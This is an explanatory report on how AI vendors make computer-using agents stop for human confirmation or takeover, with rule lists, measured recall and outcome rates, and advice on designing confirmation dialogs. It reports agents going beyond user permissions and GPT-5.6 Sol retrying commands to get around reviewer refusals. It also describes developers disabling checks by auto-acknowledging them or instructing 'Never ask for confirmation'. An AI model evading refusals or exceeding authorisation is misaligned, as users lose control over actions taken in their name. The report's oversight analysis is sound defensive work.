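
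Such a list doesn't always cover the mistakes agents make in practice. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases in which the agent removed labels from many emails at once. OpenAI's current rules clearly require confirmation for the email and the food order, but they don't clearly cover removing labels, and few people would think of setting a reminder as dangerous.

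Researchers have tried finer classifications, which help a gateway only if it can place each click in the right category. *From Interaction to Impact* (2025) used workshops with experts to develop a taxonomy of the impacts of actions in mobile apps, then tested whether language models could apply it to recorded actions. The taxonomy helped the models reason about an action's impact, but they were still unreliable on the subtler categories. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

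### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's current guide for developers requires the user to take over in very few cases. The user has to perform the last step of a password change, and has to take over if the task means getting past a safety barrier, such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection or a website's paywall.

A longer list of actions needs confirmation immediately beforehand, even if the user's original request already called for them:

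- deleting data, whether on the computer or in the cloud
- changing permissions or sharing settings, or creating lasting access such as an API key
- sending, posting or submitting something on the user's behalf
- confirming a financial transaction
- installing or running newly downloaded software
- solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs
- subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing from them
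- changing system settings
- taking medical-care actions

The remaining actions need only prior approval, so the agent may go ahead if the original request explicitly allows them. They include logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading, moving or renaming files, accepting a browser's permission prompts and passing an age check. If the request is unclear, the agent has to ask just before it acts.

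Reversibility explains only part of this order. A user can move a file back but can't reliably undo an upload once someone else has a copy. Uploading may be on the more lenient list because the user has already named the file in a request such as "email this week's report to Maria". But the user has also named the recipient, and OpenAI still requires confirmation before the agent sends the message.

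The levels also overlap. Changing the computer's password appears among the system settings that need confirmation, but the last step of any password change requires takeover. Accepting an "are you sure?" dialog needs only prior approval, even when the dialog follows a click on "Delete" and accepting it deletes the data. When two rules apply to one click, the gateway should follow the stricter one.

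OpenAI counts only the user's own words as permission. If Maria's last email asks for a copy to go to a customer, the agent can't treat that as the user's consent, even if the user pasted the email into the request. OpenAI also wants the agent to explain the action and the risk each time it asks for permission. The agent may combine several actions in one question if they are well defined and about to happen. It can therefore ask once about a list of named recipients, but it can't ask for permission to "send any emails the task requires".

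### Watch mode, between asking and not asking

Operator had another safeguard, called watch mode, for websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. The agent worked without asking about each step while the user supervised it. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused until they came back. A notice explained that the site handled sensitive data and let the user keep the task paused or monitor it.

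Watch mode could help users catch mistakes that weren't on any list. A user who was watching might have noticed labels disappearing from a whole folder of emails, even though no rule required the agent to ask about labels. The software also only had to check which site was open and whether the user was there, without working out what any particular click would do.

But a person can be active on a page without paying attention, and even someone who is watching may be too slow to stop a click on "Send". Watching also takes as long as the task. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, and a user who has to watch for that long gains little from having an agent.

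OpenAI's current rules for developers have no such level. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes other protections for Codex and ChatGPT Work users, an automatic review of actions and a confirmation policy. If a safety check pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. Neither document mentions watch mode, but OpenAI may still have it in some products.

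Anthropic has moved towards letting people do something else while Claude works. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a guide to the part of Anthropic's desktop app for general office work, describes how Claude operates background windows on recent Macs while the user keeps using the computer. The user can stop Claude at any point but doesn't have to watch.

### Google's seven categories

Google's Gemini 3.x models come with a safety service that can attach a decision to a proposed action. Google divides the actions it covers into seven policy categories:

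| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, checkout and regulated goods |
| Sensitive data modification | Changes to health, financial or government records |
| Communication tool | Emails, chat messages and drafts |
| Account creation | New accounts on websites |
| Data modification | Changes to files, sharing and deletion |
| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
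| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service and contracts |

A developer can switch off some of these checks. In Google's example, the developer disables the data modification policy so that an agent archiving old logs doesn't stop for every file. This also removes the check on deletion and sharing, which the same policy covers. OpenAI's rules require prior approval for moving a file but confirmation for deleting it.

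A developer can switch a policy off, but the service treats this only as a preference and may still require human confirmation. According to Google Cloud's guide, its terms of service forbid developers from bypassing such a request.

Google's sample instruction has agents fill in everything and stop before the final click. It covers more than the seven categories, since the agent also has to ask before it logs in to an account, downloads a file, or looks at browsing history or medical records.

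The last two are unusual because looking at something doesn't change it. But each screenshot goes to the model, so opening a medical record sends its contents to the company that runs the model. OpenAI's rules on sensitive data focus on sharing it with third parties. A gateway that follows Google's instruction has to check clicks that open a page as well as clicks that submit one.

Google's rules call for the user to take over in some cases, but its service can only allow an action, require confirmation or block it. In Google Cloud's CAPTCHA example, the model outputs an explanation that the user needs to complete the challenge, but the decision attached to the click is "require_confirmation". If the user answers "yes", the sample program has the agent click the "I'm not a robot" checkbox.

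Developers who want the agent to hand control to a person have to build that themselves. Google's example is a custom function called `yield_to_user`, which returns control to the person and gives a reason. Developers also have to finish the confirmation code in Google's guide to the Gemini models. Its sample function prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer, so a developer who copied it unchanged would approve every action.

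### Anthropic's modes, prohibitions and application tiers

Anthropic's rules depend on which product operates the computer. Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, has three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In the older version of the side panel, the user instead approves a plan and a list of sites first, and Claude works within them. In automatic mode, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks what looks unsafe and asks only when necessary. In the third mode, Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions. Automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

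In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. It must never make purchases, create accounts, trade investments or delete anything permanently, even if the user agrees. Banning these actions removes the risk that the user will approve a mistake without reading the question, but the user then has to do that part of the task.

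The published rules aren't entirely consistent. Anthropic says Claude doesn't pause to ask in the third mode, but it also requires explicit permission for some actions in all modes. The permissions guide lets Claude enter potentially sensitive information with permission, while *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits entering sensitive data. A developer copying these rules into a gateway would have to choose between the two versions.

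Sending a message is not on the list of prohibited actions or the list of actions that always need permission. If its safety check finds nothing wrong in automatic mode, Claude may therefore send the report without asking. The check looks for problems such as leaked data and malicious instructions, so it might miss an honest mistake about which Maria the user meant. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to consider manual mode, for work that involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

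Claude can also control desktop programs, and there Anthropic sorts the programs instead of the actions. In the desktop app for Claude Code, its coding agent, the user approves each program before Claude uses it. The type of program then determines what Claude can do, and Anthropic doesn't let the user change this:

| Type of program | What Claude can do |
|---|---|
| Browsers and trading platforms | See the program in screenshots |
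| Terminals and programming environments | Click and scroll, but not type or use shortcuts |
| All others | Click, type, drag and use shortcuts |

The limits are partly meant to steer Claude towards more precise tools, so that it uses the browser extension for a web page and runs a command directly instead of typing it into a terminal window. The limits also match the risks of typing into a terminal. Clicking can still do harm, because many programming environments have a "Run" button.

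When Claude first asks to use a program with broad powers, the user sees an extra warning. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives three examples. The terminal warning compares access to the program with access to a command shell, the warning for the Mac's Finder mentions reading or writing any file, and the System Settings warning mentions changing system settings. Approval normally lasts for the session, so the user sees the warning once and not before each risky click.

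In Cowork, Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency programs by default. It has also trained Claude to avoid transferring funds, modifying or deleting files, and handling sensitive data. This training is a weaker protection than blocking a program, since Anthropic warns that Claude may occasionally do these things anyway.

Anthropic doesn't provide a list of actions that need confirmation to developers who build their own products with its computer-use tool. It tells them to explain the risks and get users' consent before enabling computer use, and lets them decide when the agent should pause after that.

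### Microsoft leaves the choice to the author

Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* also gives no fixed list of actions that an agent hands back to a person. It covers Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Whoever builds the agent writes the instructions for each task and can limit the websites and programs in which it may act. Microsoft advises builders to state explicitly when the agent should submit a form or send an email, and suggests adding instructions such as "No need to ask for permission".

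This is almost the opposite of OpenAI's rule, which requires the agent to ask even when the request was explicit. The rules differ because Microsoft recommends computer use mainly for agents that work in the background, where nobody is present to answer. If an agent enters 200 invoices overnight and each has its own "Submit" button, it would have to wait at the first one under OpenAI's rule, unless it could prepare all 200 and ask about them together.

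A background agent still contacts a reviewer if it detects instructions that may be harmful. It also does so if a value is missing or the task is ambiguous, according to Microsoft's FAQ. The reviewer gets an email and types "Yes" or "No" if the agent asks for confirmation. If no one answers in time, the run stops, according to Microsoft's guide to human supervision.

Stopping is the safe choice, although it may leave a form half completed. Microsoft also warns that a reviewer who didn't start the run probably can't see what the agent has been doing. That person would have to answer from the email alone, which is little help in judging whether the agent chose the right invoice.

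In January 2026, Microsoft listed the only active model as not supporting human supervision, which meant the model could not send these requests. By May, when Microsoft's *New and improved* (2026) announced that computer-using agents were generally available, Microsoft listed both active models as supporting human supervision.

Microsoft's product roadmap lists a stricter option for September 2026, which lets an agent's author require a person's approval before the agent uses a particular tool. The agent's instructions can't override this requirement. The person can approve one call, approve the tool for the whole session or refuse. This suits a tool that sends an email, because that tool has only one effect. But Copilot Studio treats computer use as a single tool, so approving it would probably permit a whole run instead of one click on "Submit".

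### The lists compared

The table covers the vendors that name individual actions. "Not listed" means the vendor doesn't name the action in any rule, although a broader rule may still apply.

| Action | OpenAI's developer guide | Google's policies and sample instruction | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a payment | Confirmation | Confirmation or block | Prohibited |
| Send a message | Confirmation | Confirmation | Depends on the mode |
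| Delete data | Confirmation | Confirmation | Permanent deletion prohibited |
| Change who has access | Confirmation | Confirmation | Explicit permission |
| Create an account | Not listed | Confirmation | Prohibited |
| Accept legal terms | Not listed | Confirmation | Not listed |
| Accept cookies | Not listed | Takeover or confirmation | Not listed |
| Log in | Prior approval | Confirmation | Not listed |
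| Get past a CAPTCHA | Confirmation | Takeover or confirmation | Prohibited |
| Upload a file | Prior approval | Confirmation | Not listed |
| Finish a password change | Takeover | Not listed | Not listed |

The vendors agree most on handing back actions that involve money, deletion or access, where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. They agree less on whether a person should handle the small obstacles an agent meets before those actions.

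Google treats accepting cookies on a banner as giving consent on the user's behalf, so a person has to be involved. This leaves the user a privacy choice they may care about, but an agent comparing prices in ten shops could interrupt them ten times. OpenAI's list doesn't mention cookies, so the agent makes the choice without interrupting the user. A sensible compromise would be for the gateway to ask the user once whether they want optional cookies, then apply the answer on every site. A developer using Google's service would still have to pass on any confirmation requests from the service.

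**Logins.** OpenAI lets an agent log in without asking again if the user's request to visit the site explicitly allows it. Google's sample instruction has the agent ask first. Asking is useful because every click after login carries the user's authority, including clicks the user didn't foresee. However, OpenAI also advises developers, in its guidance on restricting the environment, to keep a person involved when an agent works behind a login.

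Microsoft stores login details for particular sites and programs and enters them whenever a login page appears, so an agent can work overnight. Anthropic lets the password manager 1Password fill in login details without showing them to Claude. Both arrangements can protect the password, but they don't limit what the agent does after logging in.

OpenAI lets an agent solve a CAPTCHA if the user confirms. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from bypassing CAPTCHAs. Google's sample instruction prohibits the agent from solving a CAPTCHA but also requires it to ask for confirmation before solving one.

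A CAPTCHA is meant to give a website evidence that a person is present. The user can't waive that requirement on the website's behalf, so asking them to confirm the action isn't quite the right safeguard. If the user takes over and solves the CAPTCHA, the evidence is genuine, but an unattended task has to wait until they do.

**File uploads.** Under OpenAI's rules, a user's request to email this week's report also lets the agent attach it, so the agent can finish the draft before asking for confirmation. Google's sample instruction requires confirmation before sharing a file with a third party, but it lets the agent prepare everything first, so in a mail program the agent would probably also ask just before clicking "Send".

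In both cases, the person needs to see which file the agent attached. If the question shows only the recipient, a user could approve a message to the right Maria with last week's report attached. Claude in Chrome requires explicit approval to download a file, even on a site the user trusts, but it has no specific rule for uploads. Its rule on potentially sensitive information might cover the report, depending on the contents.

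Suppose the user dictates a message and gives the agent Maria's full address. OpenAI still requires confirmation before the agent clicks "Send". Google does too, unless the developer has switched off the communication policy and the service accepts that change. In automatic mode, Claude in Chrome may send the message without asking. In Copilot Studio, the agent's author can tell it not to ask.

Asking the user to confirm before a message is sent lets them compare the finished draft with what they had decided to send and to whom. This is worth the interruption if the user said only "Maria", because the agent may have picked the wrong one. The question is much less useful if a gateway can read the recipient's address, the text and the attachments from the mail program and match all of them exactly to the request. OpenAI's rule makes no exception for that case, which makes it easier to enforce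 but will annoy people who use an agent to send many routine messages.

### When is takeover worth the trouble?

If the agent only asks a person to confirm an action, the agent still makes the final click, so a gateway has to check the target again after the person approves. In a takeover, the person sees the page and clicks the button, so the agent can't click the wrong target.

Takeover also keeps a new password from the agent, as long as the software stops taking screenshots and recording keystrokes while the person has control. If the person only confirmed the action, the agent would still need the password to enter it.

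A person who takes over needs access to the same browser or desktop as the agent. That is simple when the agent runs as an extension in the user's own browser and harder when it runs on a machine in a data centre. A reviewer can answer Microsoft's "Yes" or "No" confirmation email from anywhere, but can't use it to click anything on the agent's screen.

The agent also has to find out what happened while the user was in control. The user may have corrected the address, sent the message or closed the draft. Google's sample instruction tells the agent to get the latest screen after a confirmation, and this step is even more important after a takeover. Without it, the agent might try to send a message the user has already sent.

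### Rules about effects, applied to clicks

Most of these rules name an effect or the final step that leads to it, such as deleting data, sending a message or completing a purchase. A gateway can't apply such a rule to a click at (648, 108) until someone or something has worked out that the click will, for example, send a message.

The wording of the vendors' rules doesn't settle which clicks they cover. OpenAI's rule on "submitting" presumably covers a job application but not a search for train times, although both pages may have a button marked "Submit". Anthropic's rule covers permanent deletion, but clicking a bin icon may either move an email to the trash or erase it, depending on the program and the open folder.

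Anthropic's application tiers avoid this difficulty because they depend only on which program receives the input. The operating system can usually supply that information, so no model has to interpret the button. However, an action in one program can have effects in another. Anthropic gives the example of a link in a mail program that opens in Chrome even though the user hasn't let Claude use Chrome, in which case Claude can't see the page.

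The tiers also don't distinguish between clicks in the same program. A desktop mail program is in the group where Claude can click and type freely. Once the user has approved the program, the tier permits both a click that opens Maria's last message and one that sends the report to all staff.

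## Who decides that a given click needs a person, and how often is that right?

Before an agent can stop and ask about a click on "Send", something has to recognise that the click will send a message. Vendors place this judgement in the model that operates the computer, in a separate service that labels proposed actions, or in the developer's own code. An agent can combine all three, but only the developer's code can hold back the click.

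### A policy in the model's instructions

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with built-in computer use. Developers can give it a confirmation policy, which is text in the model's instructions that lists the actions it must ask about before taking. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the next model, explains that OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 to follow both the developer's policy and OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions. Because the policies are text, OpenAI can quickly change a rule that turns out to be wrong.

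When the model decides to ask, it writes a question to the user instead of proposing the click. Otherwise, the gateway receives an ordinary click, with no sign of whether the model considered asking.

The acting model is well placed to judge whether a click needs a person, since it has the user's request, its own plan and the recent screenshots. But if it mistakes "Send" for a save button, it has no reason to request confirmation, so leaving the decision to the model is likely to fail in the cases where confirmation would help most.

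### A label from a separate service

Google's safety service judges the action after the model has proposed it. One of Google's examples, written for an older model, shows how a request for confirmation travels:

1. The model's response contains a `click_at` call with x 60 and y 100. Attached to the call is a `safety_decision`, which holds the decision "require_confirmation" and the explanation "Must check check-box".
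2. The developer's program finds the decision before it clicks, shows the explanation to the user and waits for an answer.
3. If the user refuses, the program stops without clicking. If the user agrees, it converts the position to pixels, which gives (86, 90) on a screen of 1440 by 900, and clicks there.
4. The program adds `safety_acknowledgement: true` to the result of the action and sends it to the model with the page's address and a new screenshot.

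The acknowledgement reaches Google only after the click, so it can't prevent anything. It also doesn't record who agreed or what they saw. A program that skipped the second step could send the same acknowledgement.

OpenAI's interface has a similar mechanism. It can attach a list called `pending_safety_checks` to a proposed action, and the program has to return each check's details in a field called `acknowledged_safety_checks`. In the sample code from *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide by the cloud browser company Steel, the program sends the acknowledgement with the screenshot taken after the action, so OpenAI can refuse to continue the task only after the click has happened.

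These checks aren't necessarily about what a click will do. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one check had the code `malicious_instructions`, which warned about instructions the service had detected. Such a check wouldn't detect an honest mistake about which Maria the user meant, so a gateway shouldn't treat an empty list of checks as evidence that a click is harmless.

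### The developer's code

With both vendors, the developer's program moves the mouse, so it has to enforce any decision the model or the service makes. The program can also make its own decisions. For example, a helper that rereads the message fields before each click can apply a fixed rule to the recipient's address, which may not be visible to either vendor's service in the screenshot.

The developer also decides what happens when nobody can answer. OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample stops at any pending safety check, which is less convenient but prevents an unanswered check from being treated as approval. OpenAI advises developers to add human approval only if their application can handle it.

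### What OpenAI measured for Operator

The January 2025 system card for Operator reports a test on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it (its recall). An average over 20 categories can hide low recall in one of them, and a user who mostly sends email is affected by only a few.

OpenAI also reports that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. Without safeguards, Operator made five severe or hard-to-undo mistakes in 100 tasks, so a 90% reduction would leave about one such mistake per 200 tasks.

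That figure depends on the users as well as the model. Let r be the recall and d the chance that a person who is asked notices the mistake. If the model asks about mistaken actions as reliably as about correct ones, the share of mistakes stopped is

r × d

With r = 0.92, a 90% reduction would require users to notice about 98% of the mistakes they were asked to confirm (d ≈ 0.98). If they noticed half, confirmations would stop only 46% of mistakes. The 90% figure may instead give more weight to severe mistakes, which users are more likely to notice, but it looks optimistic as an estimate for busy users.

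OpenAI also tested a stricter safeguard in which Operator refuses certain tasks, such as banking transactions. The model refused 94% of these tasks in a synthetic test set.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting separate scores for three groups of actions:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
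| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The models were nearly perfect on payments and important messages, where it is usually obvious that they should ask. GPT-5.5 scored no higher than GPT-5.2 on general confirmation.

The system card doesn't name the metric. A score of 0.94 could mean that the model asked in 94% of the cases where it should have asked, as with Operator, or that it made the right choice in 94% of all cases, including some where it should have gone ahead without asking. The following calculation assumes the first meaning.

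### Ten steps at 94%

Suppose a task has ten steps that each need a confirmation, such as changing the sharing settings of ten folders. If the model asks about each step with probability 0.94, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes unasked is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

At Operator's 92%, the chance would be 57%, and at 98% it would be 18%.

The steps probably aren't independent, because a model that doesn't recognise one folder's sharing menu will probably miss the other nine as well. In the extreme case, the model asks about all ten steps or none of them. The chance that it misses at least one then falls to 6%, but whenever it misses one, it misses all ten. The average is 0.6 missed questions per task whether or not the steps are independent. Testing a model on ten copies of the same step would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles ten different ones.

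A step that passes unasked does harm only if it is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes on steps that need confirmation, and people notice half of the mistakes they are asked about:

| Change | Never asked about | Asked about but approved | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recall 0.94, people notice half) | 60 | 470 | 470 |
| Recall rises to 1.00 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| People notice 80% | 60 | 188 | 752 |

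The 50% and 80% figures are invented, but the comparison holds for a wide range of values. Once a model asks about 94% of risky steps, making its questions clearer is likely to prevent more harm than making it ask more reliably. This also assumes that the model asks about risky steps as often when they are mistaken as when they are correct, which is doubtful when the same model takes the steps and decides whether to ask.

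### How many questions are needless?

An agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 1.00, because recall leaves out needless questions.

In a task of 25 clicks where only the last needs confirmation, an agent that asks before 10% of the other 24 will ask an average of 2.4 needless questions per task. An agent that asks before 0.5% of them will ask one needless question in about every eight tasks. Both agents could have a recall of 0.94, but most people would tolerate only the second.

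OpenAI acknowledges that the safety checks added for GPT-6 Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but its announcement doesn't give a rate. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the paused action. In the API, the task stops, so a false alarm is more disruptive. Google's guide to its safety service doesn't give the share of actions needing confirmation that the service catches, or the rate at which it asks unnecessarily.

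The closest published figure comes from Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second model answers approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. The news site Claw Times reports that it approved 99.1% of them in OpenAI's internal use. If those approvals were right, about 99% of the requests didn't need a person. But most of the requests came from a coding agent, and a mail program may have a higher share of steps that a person should approve.

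### How Auto-review works

Codex normally works in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, and it requests approval to do anything outside it. With Auto-review on, a separate agent reviews the request, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. If this agent refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex has to find a safer way or stop and ask the user. OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

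OpenAI separates the reviewer from the agent because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run. Chrome similarly separates its critic from the agent, and also keeps web content away from the critic.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised, and 99.3% of actions caused by malicious instructions. It therefore missed about one in ten overeager actions, the more relevant kind when an agent picks the wrong recipient by mistake.

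Auto-review interrupted people roughly 200 times less often than manual approval. The reviewer refused 0.9% of requests, and Codex found a safer way after more than half of those refusals, so fewer than one request in 220 (0.45%) would have reached a person, which roughly accounts for the reduction.

The reviewer checks only the actions that are sent to it. Counting actions inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Refusals therefore made up 0.07% of actions, compared with 0.9% of requests to the reviewer, which suggests that only about 8% of actions reached it. The edge of the sandbox is a sensible trigger for reviewing commands, since the operating system can tell when a program tries to write outside its folder. But a click on "Send" in a browser the agent may already use doesn't cross that boundary, so a gateway would have to recognise the click as a final step before sending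 it to a second model for review.

In Codex, requests to let the agent operate an application still go to the user, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. Like Anthropic's application tiers, that prompt doesn't distinguish between clicks in the same program.

### GPT-6 Astra: from questions to outcomes

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured what the agent did as well as whether it asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales software. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, much like an address book with two Marias, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The table gives the rate of each unintended outcome:

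| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

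The policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol, the older model, but made little difference to Astra, which was already much more careful. It helped Sol most with transactions and much less with messages. This may be because a purchase usually ends at a recognisable checkout button, while a message may look routine until someone checks the address, but the table doesn't establish the reason. The policy had no measurable benefit for Astra against misdirected data.

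These rates come from tasks designed to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates should be lower. The table doesn't show how many questions the models asked. An agent could reach 3.0% with one question per task or with ten.

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reports that unintended outcomes fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. This test used a simpler program to connect the models to the computer and left out both the confirmation policy and Auto-review, so the drop reflects better behaviour by the model rather than better judgement about when to ask. Adding Auto-review, which uses a second model, lowered the rates to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra, preventing about four fifths of Sol's unintended outcomes and a quarter of Astra's.

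OpenAI ran the same test without these protections on three of Anthropic's models:

| Model | Unintended outcomes |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, took these measurements on tasks it selected to elicit misbehaviour. It notes that the vendors' safeguards and computer tools still differed between models. The results don't measure how well Claude in Chrome decides when to ask, because they come from a different program with different rules.

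### When the user's permission is unclear

An agent also has to remember which permission belongs to which task. OpenAI tested this with dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. Each test had a first task, five or ten related tasks and a final one. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and the confirmation policy.

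Reviewers flagged moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. They found no severe cases. In another test, the agents responded correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed a permission partway through. They were less reliable when they had to infer a change.

Auto-review has a similar weakness. OpenAI took real runs by employees' dots and had a model edit them so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the sentence where the user permitted it. It made 30 cases in each of six categories. The reviewer did somewhat worse on ambiguous permission than on the other categories, but a single case changes a category's score by more than three percentage points.

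OpenAI also ran the reviewer on 5,000 unedited requests from employees and counted how many it refused. This two-part design is a good model for testing confirmations, because a reviewer that refuses everything would do badly on the employee requests. Someone would still have to inspect the refusals to learn how many were justified.

A refusal helps only if the agent accepts it. In a test that began just after Auto-review had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A gateway should recognise a second attempt to cause the same effect and not treat it as a new request.

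### How a confirmation gets lost

The starter code in Steel's guide acknowledges every safety check automatically. The Python version has a setting for this, `auto_acknowledge_safety`, that is on by default, and the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions behave the same way. The Go version prints each warning as it acknowledges it, so a log could list every warning even though nobody had considered any of them. Steel tells developers to change this before using the code in production, but the agent will still run smoothly if they forget.

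The setting is tempting because an unacknowledged check stops the agent. In the forum thread about the `malicious_instructions` warning, OpenAI's interface rejected the program's next request with an error, which made the safety check look much like a fault. The developer asked how to avoid the error or have the agent ignore it and continue.

Another thread, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present*, describes the opposite problem. A developer received the reasoning summary "Confirming action X with user" but no pending checks. The program had nothing to acknowledge, and repeating the request ended the task. A second developer had the same trouble with questions that arrived as ordinary text.

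This probably happened because two separate mechanisms were involved: the model was following its training to ask the user, and the list belonged to the service that checks proposed actions. A program that checks only the list will miss the model's questions. It also needs to show those questions to the user and send the answers back as ordinary messages.

One developer in the thread found a quicker solution, an instruction that began "Never ask for confirmation." It seemed to work, but it removed the model's own safeguard. OpenAI shut down that model, computer-use-preview, on 23 July 2026, according to Orgo, which provides computers for agents. After testing, OpenAI revised its confirmation policies for dots, and the revisions also worked in the tested scenarios where someone had told the agent never to ask permission.

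A developer can test for both failures before release. One test sends the program a made-up action that requires confirmation and checks that no click happens until someone answers. The other sends a question as plain text and checks that it appears on the user's screen.

### What the person needs to see

Even when the question arrives, it may not contain enough to answer it:

| Question | What the person learns | What is missing |
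|---|---|---|
| "Click at (648, 108)?" | A position | Everything else |
| Google's "Must check check-box" | The kind of control | Which box, and what ticking it agrees to |
| Operator's question about a drafted email | The recipient, the purpose and that the agent will send it | The exact text, unless the person looks at the draft |
| Operator's question about deleting all emails with a certain label | The label and that the agent will delete them | How many there are, and whether the user can get them back |

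In the last example, the screenshot in OpenAI's system card shows two selected emails. The question would have been the same for two thousand.

To judge a click, a person needs to know the target, the recipient, the data and the effect. Suppose the agent has picked the customer named Maria. A gateway that can read the mail program's fields could show this:

```
Send this email?

Clicking "Send" in the window "New message" will send one email to maria@customer.example, an address outside your company. You can't take the email back once it's sent. Its text is "Hi Maria, here are this week's figures." and the attachment is report.pdf, last changed today at 09:12.

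You asked for "Maria". Your address book has two.

[Send to maria@customer.example]   [Don't send]
```

The line about the address book is probably the most useful, because it points out the choice the agent made for the user, which is where a mistake is most likely. The first button's wording also helps, since a person who presses it has to look at the address again.

The gateway should fill in these lines from the mail program and the user's request, not from the agent's explanation, which might include only the name "Maria". If the gateway can't read the full address, it should show "address unknown" instead of leaving the line out, so that the person knows to check the draft. After the person answers, the gateway has to check that the fields still match what it showed.

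Showing a person more detail doesn't always help, because they can compare one address and one attachment in a few seconds but will skim a page of them. If three of a message's 20 recipients are outside the company, the gateway could list those three first.

In the history-aware critic study, even the researchers were right about only 72% of the actions they judged from screenshots. A user who is busy with other work and has approved the last 30 requests without finding a mistake may well do worse.

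A company can estimate d for its own staff by replacing the recipient or the attachment in a few confirmations in a test account and counting how many of the errors people notice. If they catch 12 of 20 with the agent's one-sentence question and 17 of 20 with the recipient and attachment listed, the longer question is probably worth the extra seconds. The planted errors need to be rare, because people who expect a mistake in every second question will read more carefully than they do at work.
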